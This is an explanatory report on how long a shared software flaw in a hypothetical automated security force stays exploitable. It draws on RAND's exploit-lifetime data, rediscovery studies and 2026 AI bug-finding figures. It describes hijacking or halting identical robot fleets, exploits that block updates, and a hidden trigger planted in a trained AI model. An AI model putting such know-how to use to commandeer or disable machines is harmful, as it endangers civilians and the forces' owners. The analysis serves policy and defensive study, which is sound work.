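# How long a shared flaw in an automated security force stays usable: exploit lifetimes, patch speed and isolation

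## Shared flaws in automated security forces

An automated security force is a police force or army whose machines carry out orders with few or no human enforcers. No government has one yet. A government that built one would have good reason to run the same software on every machine, since one design is cheaper to buy, maintain and update than a dozen. A flaw in that software would then be in every machine. To exploit it, an adversary (such as a foreign state, an armed opposition or a faction inside the government) would have to find the flaw while the owner was unaware of it, get an attack through to the machines, and have the attack take effect before the owner repaired them.

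### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and air gaps

A vulnerability is a mistake in a system that lets someone make it do what its owner does not intend. One definition from NIST, the US agency for technical standards, covers both weaknesses that a person may exploit on purpose and those that an event may trigger by accident.

An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, a set of teaching definitions, calls it a tool. Someone can know about a vulnerability for a long time without having an exploit for it. Many exploits rely on several vulnerabilities in sequence, so fixing any one of them may stop the whole attack.

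A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people responsible for fixing it do not know about, or for which no fix yet exists. NIST's entry for *zero day attack* is narrower and covers only previously unknown vulnerabilities. The wider sense suits a security force better because a robot with a known but unrepaired flaw is still open to attack, although its owner can take precautions.

A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. Installing a patch on every affected machine can take more work than writing it. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014, was a single-line coding error. The security specialist Dan Geer argued in Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor* that it was still hard to fix in practice because so many machines contained it.

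An air gap is the physical separation of a network from the internet and from every less trusted network. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017), a glossary from the US Election Assistance Commission, also bases its definition on the lack of a physical connection. Data can still cross when a person carries it over, for instance on a memory stick. An air gap makes vulnerabilities harder for an attacker to reach but doesn't remove them, and it also makes them harder for the owner to repair.

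### Why identical machines fail together

A shared flaw, or common-mode flaw, is a weakness present in every machine of a force because all of them run the same software, hardware or trained model. Geer quotes a NIST description of the software case, in which one design mistake makes all the "redundant copies" of a program fail in the same circumstances. Spare vehicles give an army some protection against isolated breakdowns, but not against a fault in code that every vehicle runs, because whatever triggers the fault in the first vehicle will also trigger it in the spare.

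In 2007, the computers on eight American F-22 fighter jets failed together as the jets crossed the international date line. The losses included navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the date line, Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre argues that if an adversary can hack one weapon that chooses its own targets, others of the same type are probably open to the same attack, so a military should account for the damage that all of them could do at once.

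Different kinds of machines can share a flaw. In 2025, two robot dogs and two humanoids from the manufacturer Unitree had the same vulnerability. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, traces their built-in software to a common codebase. A shared flaw can also lie in the service that relays commands to the machines. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a researcher found he or she could use a digital certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum to send commands to others in the same region, because the certificates granted far too much authority. A trained AI model can also carry a shared flaw, such as the hidden trigger that DeGeurin describes in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (2026).

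In 2003 seven security experts warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and were therefore open to the same viruses and worms at the same time. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* notes that a trade group whose members had complaints against Microsoft commissioned their paper. One of the seven, Bruce Schneier, later compared such a monoculture to the single variety of potato that failed across Ireland in the 1840s. His *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) also acknowledges that another security expert, Marcus Ranum, had flatly rejected the argument. The potato comparison is loose for office computers, which differ in their settings and programs even when they share an operating system. It fits an automated security force better, because one owner sets up every machine.

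A cautious government could buy from two makers, which would help, though perhaps less than it seems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that if a few AI systems write most software, programs from unconnected organisations may contain the same mistakes. It adds that a simple instruction to vary the code might be enough to prevent this. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which examined teams of AI agents that write and review code together, provides some evidence for the concern. The teams produced fewer vulnerabilities overall, but in code that the reviewers had rated fit to use, certain types of vulnerability became more common with each round of review, and many of these blind spots recurred across different models.

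Human enforcers usually fail one at a time. Scharre calls people "idiosyncratic" and thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them across a battlefield would make exactly the same mistake. People can also disregard an order that makes no sense. A soldier told over the radio to attack his own side, for example, will probably take the order for an enemy trick.

The American Patriot air-defence system is a partial test case for shared flaws. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. Small Wars Journal attributes that episode to a single battery's identification system and contrasts it with a future error that would recur in every unit running the same AI model. Scharre's account suggests the problem was already wider in 2003. Another battery locked on to a friendly F-16 the day after the first aircraft was lost, and in training Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on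 friendly planes. In this account, the people in charge limited the losses by halting the system once they saw that something was wrong.

People can fail together as well. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) observes that human checks break down when enough people coordinate or have the same blind spot, and armies have carried out atrocious orders in large numbers. Human enforcers still make misuse harder, because someone who wants to misuse an army of people has to win over a great many of them, and some of them may reveal the plan.

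### The life of one flaw

Suppose a government patrols all its cities with one model of armed robot, and the robots take their orders over a central command network. A programmer at the manufacturer writes the routine that reads incoming messages but overlooks one rare kind of faulty message, and the testers never send one. The routine goes into every robot, and at first nobody knows it has a flaw.

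Then a foreign intelligence service gets hold of a robot, takes its software apart and finds the mistake. The flaw's lifetime starts with this private discovery by an adversary and ends when the flaw becomes known or disappears. To build a working exploit, the service's engineers must work out what the mistake allows them to do and make the effect dependable. Some mistakes never yield anything useful, but in this case the engineers succeed. This starts the window before use, the period in which an adversary holds a working exploit that the owner does not know about.

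The exploit still has to reach the robots. It might travel over the command network, through a supplier, or on equipment that mechanics plug in. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) warns that the ability to update a whole fleet at once also greatly increases the scale of software threats. Robots might also infect each other. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the researchers who disclosed the Unitree flaw said that an infected robot could find and compromise others within radio range.

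Attackers can take over a system long before they use it. Geer describes hijacked home and office routers that kept working normally, so their owners could not tell. The hijackers could use the routers at once or hold them for later. The intelligence service in the example likewise holds its access until a crisis.

A service that waits to use an exploit risks losing it. The manufacturer may find the mistake in a routine review, or a second adversary may find it and expose it through clumsy use. A new version of the software may also drop the faulty routine for an unrelated reason, disabling the exploit before any defender has noticed the flaw. The service may learn that the exploit no longer works only when it tries to attack.

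In this case the flaw survives until the chosen day, when the service sends its signal and the robots stop in every city. This ends the window before use and opens the window after first use, which runs from the first attack until the owner has repaired, disconnected or replaced enough machines to end the attack's effect. The government sees within moments that its robots have stopped, but it takes longer to learn why. Engineers must rule out a breakdown, find the faulty routine, and write a patch. They must also test the patch before installing it, because a bad one sent to every robot could disable them all again. Robots that still respond over the network can be patched remotely, but the rest may each need a visit from a mechanic. The government could also disconnect the robots from the network to block further commands from the attacker, but robots that depend on central orders would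 then be of little use.

The window closes when enough machines are working again, which may be well before the last one is. How long the attacker needs depends on the aim. A short stoppage might be long enough for a crowd to take a palace but too short to help an invading army that needs weeks. Scharre reasons similarly about accidents, where the possible damage grows with the time between the first failure and the moment a person can correct it. A visible attack also reveals the flaw, so an adversary who uses the exploit for a minor aim may not have it for a major one.

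### Stopping machines and commandeering them

The attack in the example only stopped the robots. To commandeer them, the service would have had to make them carry out its own orders, which usually takes more access and knowledge. A complicated machine can fail in many ways, and almost any of them is enough for an attacker who only wants to stop it. The F-22s' computers crashed without any attack. An attacker who wants to command a machine has to keep it running, know how its orders are built, get past any checks on who may give them, and keep the rightful operator out. To take over a whole force, the attacker must do this across many machines while the owner tries to take them back.

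Security researchers have shown both effects on cars, disabling some driving functions and taking remote control of others. The Unitree flaw also allowed both. Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers who found it, told IEEE Spectrum that their published demonstration only restarted the robot, but that an attacker could install hidden software that sent out the robot's data and blocked firmware updates. Makris was worried about a police force in Nottinghamshire, England, that had begun testing one of the affected robot dogs. Such software would lengthen both windows, since the owner would see nothing unusual beforehand and would have trouble installing the repair afterwards.

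Poor design can eliminate the difference in difficulty. The Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, had a control interface with no login. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026) reports that anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it or trigger its emergency stop. But an intruder had to connect to that particular robot's network, so one connection would not give them control of a fleet.

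### Two readings of a wide window

Rulers have always needed people to enforce their orders, and those people can stall, desert or refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse or delay unlawful orders, which at the extreme could make a full-blown coup possible. On one reading, a shared flaw that stays usable for a long time restores some of this restraint. A tyrant with a machine army could not rule out that someone is able to switch it off, and an opposition far too weak to fight the machines might be able to stop them.

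A shared flaw is a poor substitute for a soldier's conscience. A soldier who refuses is responding to the order, but an exploit works as well against police protecting a polling station as against troops firing on a crowd, and whoever holds it decides when to use it for their own reasons. A secret flaw also can't deter a ruler who hasn't heard of it, and a ruler who learns the details will have it patched. Any deterrence would have to come from a general suspicion that such flaws exist.

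On the other reading, a wide window endangers everyone who lives near the machines. Scharre expects adversaries to have strong incentives to hack autonomous weapons and turn them on the forces that own them. A hostile party could also turn armed police robots on civilians. An insider could use the same flaw to take over the force and keep it without having to persuade any officers.

The hopeful reading roughly requires an adversary only to stop a tyrant's machines, while the frightening one requires taking control of them. If taking control is harder, an adversary should more often be able to stop the machines than to use them for a massacre. That is some comfort, but whoever switches off a legitimate police force leaves the population exposed to them.

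### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody can measure either window directly, because no fully automated force exists. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes how the speed of operations is reducing human supervision to rubber-stamping. This seriously weakens supervision, but there are still people in the system.

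The evidence therefore comes from commercial software, state networks, weapons and robots, all of which differ from an automated force. Commercial software has by far the fullest records, but its users install patches when it suits them, whereas a government could order its whole fleet updated. State networks are more like an automated force in their secrecy and isolation, as weapons mostly are, but because of that secrecy governments publish little about how either fails. Robots on sale today are the most physically similar, but they may be a poor guide to how well a government would protect machines its survival depended on.

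## How long an unknown flaw survives

An adversary who finds a flaw in an army of robots and wants to save it for a crisis has to guess how long it will stay usable. Until 2017 there was little public evidence about this, because people who hold secret exploits do not disclose them. That year *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, analysed a private collection of more than 200 exploits, many of them still secret. AI has since changed how quickly people find flaws, so the figures from this report and other studies of that period are pre-2025 baselines.

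### RAND's collection of exploits

The exploits came from a private research group that Ablon and Bogart call by the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so the collection is a rough stand-in for what a capable state might hold. It contains 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, about a quarter of them for Microsoft products. Another 20 to 30 were too sensitive for the group to share.

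Three analysts used the group's files to establish when it had discovered each vulnerability. They then searched public databases, mailing lists and security notices for signs that somebody else had found it. They counted a flaw as known if anyone had mentioned it in public, even as an ordinary bug without recognizing it as a security problem. By March 2016, other people had made 75 of the flaws public, and BUSBY had disclosed eight itself. Another 66 were still secret in current products. Thirteen were in products that nobody maintained anymore, so they would never be patched, and 21 were absent from the latest version of a product because its programmers had rewritten the code. The analysts could not determine the status of the remaining 24.

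Ablon and Bogart estimated lifetimes from 127 flaws that had a recorded discovery date and were either still secret or had been made public by someone else. About half were still secret, and averaging only the public ones would have underestimated lifetimes. They therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. A flaw that has stayed secret for three years counts as surviving those three years and is left out of the calculation after that. They estimated that a quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years of their private discovery, half within 5.07 years, and that a quarter lasted longer than 9.53 years.

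The records did not run long enough to give an average directly, so Ablon and Bogart assumed that a secret flaw runs the same risk of exposure every year, however long it has already lasted. The best-fitting rate was 0.145 a year, which gives a mean lifetime of 1/0.145, or 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. If the assumption holds, the share of flaws still secret after *t* years is e^(−*t*/6.9), which can be compared with the observed share.

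| | Observed | Constant-rate curve |
|---|---|---|
| Share public within one year | 21% | 13.5% |
| A quarter public by | 1.51 years | 2.0 years |
| Half public by | 5.07 years | 4.8 years |
| Three quarters public by | 9.53 years | 9.6 years |

The curve fits the data closely except at the start. In the first year, 26 of the 127 flaws became public, well above what a constant rate predicts. In each of the next four years, about one in ten of the remaining flaws became public. A likely reason for the higher first-year rate is that other people quickly find the easy flaws. The near-perfect match at 9.5 years is less reliable than it looks, because only three exploits had been under observation for nine years or more, and the exposure of one of them lowered the estimated survival rate from 33% to 20%.

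Building an exploit took little time by comparison. Once a vulnerability was found, the median time to a fully working exploit was 22 days, and 71% took a month or less. One in ten took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955. Before that, the developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed took roughly a month to find a suitable vulnerability. An adversary with the right staff and equipment would therefore need a couple of months to get an exploit and could then hope to keep it for years.

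However, the 6.9 years measures how long a flaw stays secret, not how long an exploit stays usable. The developers said their exploits usually stopped working because programmers had changed the code for unrelated reasons, and less often because someone else had found the flaw. The 127 flaws exclude the 21 that such changes removed. In software that changes often, the usable life of an exploit must be shorter than 6.9 years, perhaps much shorter. Other omissions suggest longer lifetimes. The 13 flaws in abandoned products will stay open for as long as anyone runs those products, and the exploits that BUSBY held back were probably still secret.

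### The 5.7% figure

Ablon and Bogart also found that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret vulnerabilities within a year. This does not fit with the mean lifetime of 6.9 years, which comes from the same collection. If a stockpile lost 5.7% of its flaws every year, the average flaw would last about 17 years. A mean of 6.9 years implies a yearly loss of 13.5%.

The explanation is how they calculated the smaller figure. Ablon's slide deck, which has the same title as the report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, describes an imagined organisation that checks its stockpile once a year. At each check it calculates the share of flaws that outsiders have made public, discards those flaws, and carries on collecting. The 5.7% is the median of these yearly shares.

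This stockpile contained 192 exploits, including those for abandoned products, those whose flaws had been removed by code rewrites, and those of uncertain status. Those three groups increase the total but add little or nothing to the count of discoveries. In the median year, only about 48% of the stockpile was secret flaws in current products. Flaws that BUSBY found during the year also count in full, although outsiders had only part of the year to find them. A median also doesn't show how bad the worst years were, and the yearly shares varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points.

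An adversary with one newly found flaw should therefore use the survival data, which put the risk of exposure in the first year at about one in five. The 5.7% figure is more useful to someone who manages a large, ageing stockpile, but it depends on how often they check, because the same method gives 0.87% for a 90-day interval and 40% for the whole 14 years. Ablon and Bogart point out that anyone who leaves out the interval can use the data to support almost any view.

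Clary (2017) points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that RAND measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government stockpiling mostly worry about rival agencies finding the same flaws in secret. Nobody outside those agencies has data on how often that happens. A rival's secret discovery would not stop the adversary in the robot example from using the flaw, at least until the rival used it too and exposed it. The government that owns the robots would be worse off, because two enemies would then have the same exploit.

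### How often two people find the same flaw

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied rediscovery using the reports that people send to software makers. They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system, and OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed. More than one party had independently reported 12.7% of them. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but the records there are poor. Two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other, and OpenSSL's list credits just one of them.

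These numbers come from a revised version. The first version relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database, but many of those duplicates were Google's automated testing system reporting a bug repeatedly, or one person reporting it twice. Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted the mistake within weeks, in *What You See Is What You Get*. They also withdrew a claim that their rates applied to the secret stockpile of flaws held by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. They checked the Chrome entries by hand and filtered the Firefox ones, which lowered both rates by about three percentage points. Their main conclusion, that rediscovery is more common than earlier studies had suggested, did not change.

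Herr and colleagues explicitly disagree with RAND's low rates, especially the figure of under 1% for 90 days. In their own data, 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws had a second finder within three months. But the two teams measured different periods. In RAND's BUSBY data, the period starts when somebody finds a flaw and keeps it secret. In the data of Herr and colleagues, it starts when somebody reports the flaw to its maker, so the flaw is no longer secret. It ends when a patch comes out, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that the maker has fixed. Some of these periods may have been as short as a week. The 21.9% for Android is therefore not a yearly risk of exposure, and converting it into one would require knowing how long each flaw was open to a second report.

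The searchers were different too. Many of the people who report bugs to Google or Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, do it for rewards. They often use similar automated tools and look where others have just found bugs. The exploit developers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart described the same habit, and one compared it to children's football, where everybody runs after the ball. Some exploit developers avoid automated tools and read code by hand to find flaws that the others will miss.

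The choice of flaws also matters. A maker can rate a bug as severe even if nobody could build a reliable exploit from it, whereas every flaw in BUSBY's collection had seemed worth trying to exploit. Herr and colleagues cite figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, showing that 16.9% of the most severe flaws had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the flaws an intelligence service would want most are also the ones other people are least likely to report.

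One small piece of evidence comes from a real state arsenal, the NSA hacking tools leaked by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. The leak included five serious vulnerabilities, and Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found one of them. They warn against relying on this 20% rate, since the leaked flaws may not resemble the rest of the agency's stock.

RAND's data are the better guide to flaws that skilled people choose and then hide. The work of Herr and colleagues is a warning about software that many people search at once. An adversary whose exploit depends on a flaw in Android, for example, should expect others to find that flaw much sooner than if it were in an obscure motor controller.

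### The seller's objection

Logan Brown, the head of Exodus Intelligence, a company that sells zero-days, thought RAND's lifetimes were far too long. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown said the average shelf life was closer to one year, with a minimum of one month and a maximum of three years. In RAND's data, an estimated 63% of flaws were still secret after three years. Brown gave no data, but someone who sells exploits has good reason to notice when they stop working.

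Part of the difference is probably a matter of definition. A customer who buys an exploit wants it to work on the current version of a product, so for a seller, an exploit's shelf life ends when a routine update breaks it. Ablon and Bogart left such cases out of their survival analysis, although their interviews suggest that these cases are the majority.

A seller may also be thinking mainly of exploits that have already expired, which shortens the average. In Ablon and Bogart's report, for example, BUSBY had bought nine of its vulnerabilities from outsiders, and the seven that became public had lasted 1.4 years on average. Exodus also had a policy that cut some lifetimes short. According to Ablon and Bogart, it announced in 2016 that it would disclose the flaws in its subscription service after only 90 days so that the maker could issue a patch.

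Brown's other point, which is harder to answer, was that the security industry had grown every year and that patches and disclosures had become much more common in the previous five years or so. RAND's estimate pools flaws from 14 years, so it could already have been out of date for new flaws when it was published. Ablon and Bogart could not settle this, because the group's recent flaws had not been around long enough to show how long they would last. One year is therefore a sensible low estimate for the lifetime of an exploit against popular commercial software with frequent updates.

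### The age of a flaw

A flaw's age runs from the day a programmer writes it into the code, but its lifetime as an exploit starts when an adversary discovers it, which may be much later. If a bug was in a program for ten years, an exploit for it would have worked for ten years only for someone who knew about the bug from the beginning. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL for years before its two finders came across it. If either had kept it for a future attack, the other would have exposed it in less than a week.

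Studies of code history show that old flaws are common. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, a 2010 conference paper by Clark, Frei and colleagues, describes earlier work by Ozment and Schechter on the OpenBSD operating system. After 15 releases and seven and a half years, 61% of the original code remained, and it accounted for 62% of the vulnerabilities found. Finding the first half of those took more than two and a half years. Clark and colleagues found that 61% of the vulnerabilities in Windows Vista also dated from earlier versions of Windows, many of them from Windows 2000, which was released seven years before Vista.

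A new security robot may therefore contain flaws much older than its design, because its manufacturer will probably reuse an existing operating system and existing software for cameras, radios and motors. The age figures give some indication of how many undiscovered flaws an adversary could find, but very little of how long any one flaw will stay secret after the adversary finds it. If the risk of exposure is constant, as Ablon and Bogart assumed, a flaw that has gone unnoticed for ten years is as likely to be exposed in the next year as one that has gone unnoticed for two.

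### The honeymoon effect

Clark and colleagues found that new software usually has a quiet period before anyone reports the first exploitable flaw, and that the next ones come faster. They call this the honeymoon effect. It is surprising because newly released software still has all its mistakes, including the ones that are easiest to find. Users report many ordinary bugs at first and fewer as time goes on.

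"Familiarity Breeds Contempt" examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and server software. The median time from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability was 110 days, and the range was one day to more than three years. The paper counted a release as having a honeymoon if this first wait was longer than the gap between the first and second vulnerabilities, which was true of 62% of releases. If people found flaws at a steady rate, about half of releases would meet this definition by chance, so the effect is moderate. The first wait was typically about one and a half times as long as the gap that followed, and 1.8 times as long for major releases.

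Clark and colleagues attribute the honeymoon to the time attackers need to learn a new system. The first flaw is seldom an easy one that the makers should have caught. In 77% of cases it also affected earlier versions, so it had already escaped notice at least once. Relative to the gap that followed, the honeymoon was almost twice as long when the first flaw was in new code as when it was in old code, which attackers may have been studying for years. Finding one flaw may also teach people the methods and tools for finding the next, or attract more people to the search.

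A government that introduces a new model of robot could therefore have a calm first year and wrongly conclude that the software is sound, when its enemies might still be learning how it works. Because the machines are identical, enemies have to learn only one, and what they learn remains useful for as long as the code stays the same. Clark and colleagues suggest that automatically varying the software from copy to copy might extend the honeymoon, or even give old software a second one, but a force that runs the same program on every machine gives up that protection.

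### What carries over to a government's own software

All of these figures come from products that anybody can buy or download. A government's security robots would run at least some software that outsiders never see. Far fewer people would search that code for flaws to fix, so a flaw that an adversary had already found would tend to stay secret for longer. Adversaries would also find fewer flaws to begin with, because far fewer of them could study the code. That reduces the chance that anyone holds an exploit, but it doesn't shorten the life of an exploit that somebody already holds.

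Ablon and Bogart found almost no difference in mean lifetime between open-source software (6.5 years) and closed-source software (6.9 years). Closed source here means products such as Windows, which anyone can buy and take apart, although nobody outside Microsoft may read the source code. The comparison therefore does not show whether secrecy makes a difference. Ablon and Bogart caution that one group's collection cannot represent every kind of software and may lack, for example, code that an organisation writes for its own use.

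How well a government could keep its enemies away from the software depends on where the machines work. A police robot on a street is easier to capture than a missile in a guarded store, because a crowd can drag the robot into a van. A foreign state needs only one robot to study the software. It could also get the software from suppliers or former employees. Secrecy would probably do more to delay a determined state than to stop it.

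Part of the delay would be in building the exploit. BUSBY's developers could work quickly because they knew the common platforms and could reuse parts of earlier exploits. They would have to start from nothing with an unfamiliar robot, so 22 days looks optimistic. But much of the work in making a commercial exploit dependable comes from the variety of computers it has to run on. Some developers test every combination of version and settings about a thousand times. If every machine in a force had the same version and settings, developers could skip most of that work.

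Frequent updates would make a larger difference. If most commercial exploits stop working because programmers happen to rewrite the code, a government that leaves one approved version of its software unchanged for years prevents the most common way that exploits are lost. Armed forces have reasons to do this, since every change to a weapon needs testing. A flaw in such code might well outlast RAND's 6.9 years. A government that revised its software every few months would disable some of its enemies' exploits without knowing about them, though it would also introduce new mistakes.

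Not all of the software would be secret, however. Thousands of outsiders might find a flaw in a common operating system or radio chip inside the robot, so the flaw's lifetime should be closer to the commercial figures. One to two years is a reasonable guess for these parts if the government keeps them up to date. For purpose-built code that rarely changes, RAND's mean of 6.9 years is a better starting point, though it could easily be too low. Both figures are guesses by analogy, since no one has published lifetimes for software of this kind.

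Finding and fixing one flaw may not help the government much. Different searchers seldom find the same vulnerability, which Ablon and Bogart say may be because there are so many or because each one is very hard to find. If there are many, an adversary who loses one exploit can soon build another. Some of their evidence suggests that flaws do cluster. Twenty-four of BUSBY's exploits used vulnerabilities very close in the code to ones that had become public, and nine of the 24 vulnerabilities were still secret even though the makers had patched the nearby ones.

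Many people searching for flaws can clear out a cluster like this. Ablon and Bogart report that after researchers learned that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, had used flaws in font handling, so many people looked for similar flaws that they nearly eliminated the whole class. A government that keeps its code secret cannot count on so many outside searchers and would have to pay its own. It could hire exploit developers to attack its robots full-time. The lifetime of an enemy's exploit would then depend largely on how good those developers were and whether anyone acted on what they found.

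## How automated bug-finding changes the life of a flaw

RAND's mean lifetime of 6.9 years comes from a time when a skilled developer needed about a month to find one suitable vulnerability. AI models can now do much of this work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability-finding, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

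Automated bug-finding helps an adversary who wants to keep an exploit for a crisis find flaws more often, but it also helps other people find each flaw sooner. Both effects change the average number of working exploits the adversary holds, which is the number it obtains per year multiplied by the number of years each one lasts. As a rough example, an adversary that obtains one exploit every two years, each lasting 6.9 years, holds about 3.5 at a time. If exploits come and go at random, its chance of having at least one on a given day is 1 − e^(−3.45), or 97%.

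If AI triples both the adversary's rate of discovery and the rate at which flaws become known, each exploit lasts only 2.3 years, but the adversary still has a 97% chance of holding at least one. If flaws become known ten times as fast while the adversary's discoveries only triple, its average stock falls to about one exploit, and its chance of holding at least one falls to 64%. The starting rates are invented, but whatever they are, shorter lifetimes protect the owner only if they shrink by a larger factor than the adversary's discoveries grow. An adversary whose exploits expire quickly can also stop hoarding them and search for new ones when a crisis approaches.

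### Rediscovery in 2026

People who report a flaw in an open-source program usually agree with its maintainers to keep the flaw secret until a patch is ready, an arrangement called an embargo. In April 2026, contributors to a public security mailing list discussed ending embargoes for flaws found with AI, since anyone who asks a model a similar question should get a similar answer. One contributor, Clemens Lang, had seen several independent groups that use AI report the same flaw during the embargo. Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, were getting duplicate reports within the few days it takes to accept a fix.

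This testimony from people who handle the reports is good evidence that quick rediscovery happens. It doesn't show how often, because neither person said what share of reports had duplicates. ROI AI, a company in the same discussion, had seen little evidence of duplicates after reporting about a dozen flaws to one large project, but so few reports to a single project can't settle much either.

Some counts of duplicate findings exist, but they are hard to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and publishes a ledger of the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in early September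 to more than 1,650 in early November, or about 22% of all entries. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports are still pending.

That may be right, but a jump from two to 1,650 in eight weeks looks more like a change in record-keeping than a wave of rediscovery. Garrity notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. Some duplicates may also be Anthropic's own models finding the same flaw repeatedly. Herr and colleagues had to correct their Chrome figures in 2017 because of the same problem. Individual cases are more convincing evidence of rediscovery. In an earlier analysis, VulnCheck found several ledger entries where a patch seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. In a similar case, a group called AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic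 reported it.

People who sell exploits describe the same trend. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, an essay for the security firm Margin Research, d'Antoine (2026) writes that zero-days now become public much more quickly. The essay's "half-day" is a flaw that the maker still doesn't know about, in software that AI models search so heavily that a buyer must assume the flaw will not last. A rival is also more likely to have the same exploit already. Like Logan Brown's 2017 estimate of a one-year shelf life, this is a trader's judgement that isn't backed by published data on lifetimes.

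The half-day applies mainly to popular products, because AI companies have the most reason to train their models on those. A police robot's Linux system would be a popular product, but the code that controls its arm might not be.

### Google's figures for disclosure and attack

The broadest measurements come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published in September 2026. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports its main figures. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The number that attackers were known to exploit rose more slowly, from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. Zero-day attacks rose from eight a month to 11, although August alone had 22.

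Google's researchers therefore attribute most of the growth in attacks to people who quickly turn published flaws into exploits. In a statement quoted in *Google* (Greig, 2026), they contrast this with "a flood of new zero-days", which they did not see. This is mildly reassuring for the owner of a robot force, but the study could count only detected attacks. If an intelligence service found ten flaws with AI and saved them all for a crisis, they would not appear in the figures.

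The researchers also compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. Half of the AI-found flaws let an attacker run programs on the target remotely, against 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, while the other flaws were 28% medium and 69% low. That leaves about 3% of each group with higher ratings, so the most serious flaws were no more common among those AI found. Google thinks the difference is largely because people tend to point AI at critical systems. It also cautions that public records understate how many flaws AI finds.

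Disclosure counts do not measure how long a flaw stays secret. A doubling of disclosures suggests that more secret flaws are being exposed, but it does not mean that the average secret flaw lasts half as long. Epoch AI, a research group that examined the rise in disclosures at 21 major organisations, thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise, though perhaps not all. If many of the new disclosures concern minor flaws that no intelligence service would have stockpiled, the effect on lifetimes is smaller than the totals suggest.

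Attackers have also begun to find zero-days with AI. In May 2026 Google described the first case where it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

### More flaws found than fixed

Even after a friendly searcher finds a flaw, an exploit for it keeps working until somebody writes and installs a patch. The Glasswing record shows how many flaws can be waiting for patches. Anthropic (2026) gives the following totals for the open-source flaws its models had found by 2 November.

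| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, reviewed or not | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Only 12% of the reported flaws had a patch, but some maintainers had received their reports recently, so the comparison with May is more informative. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to the same mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on 22 May. Over roughly the next five months, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. The patched share doubled, but the number of unpatched reported flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

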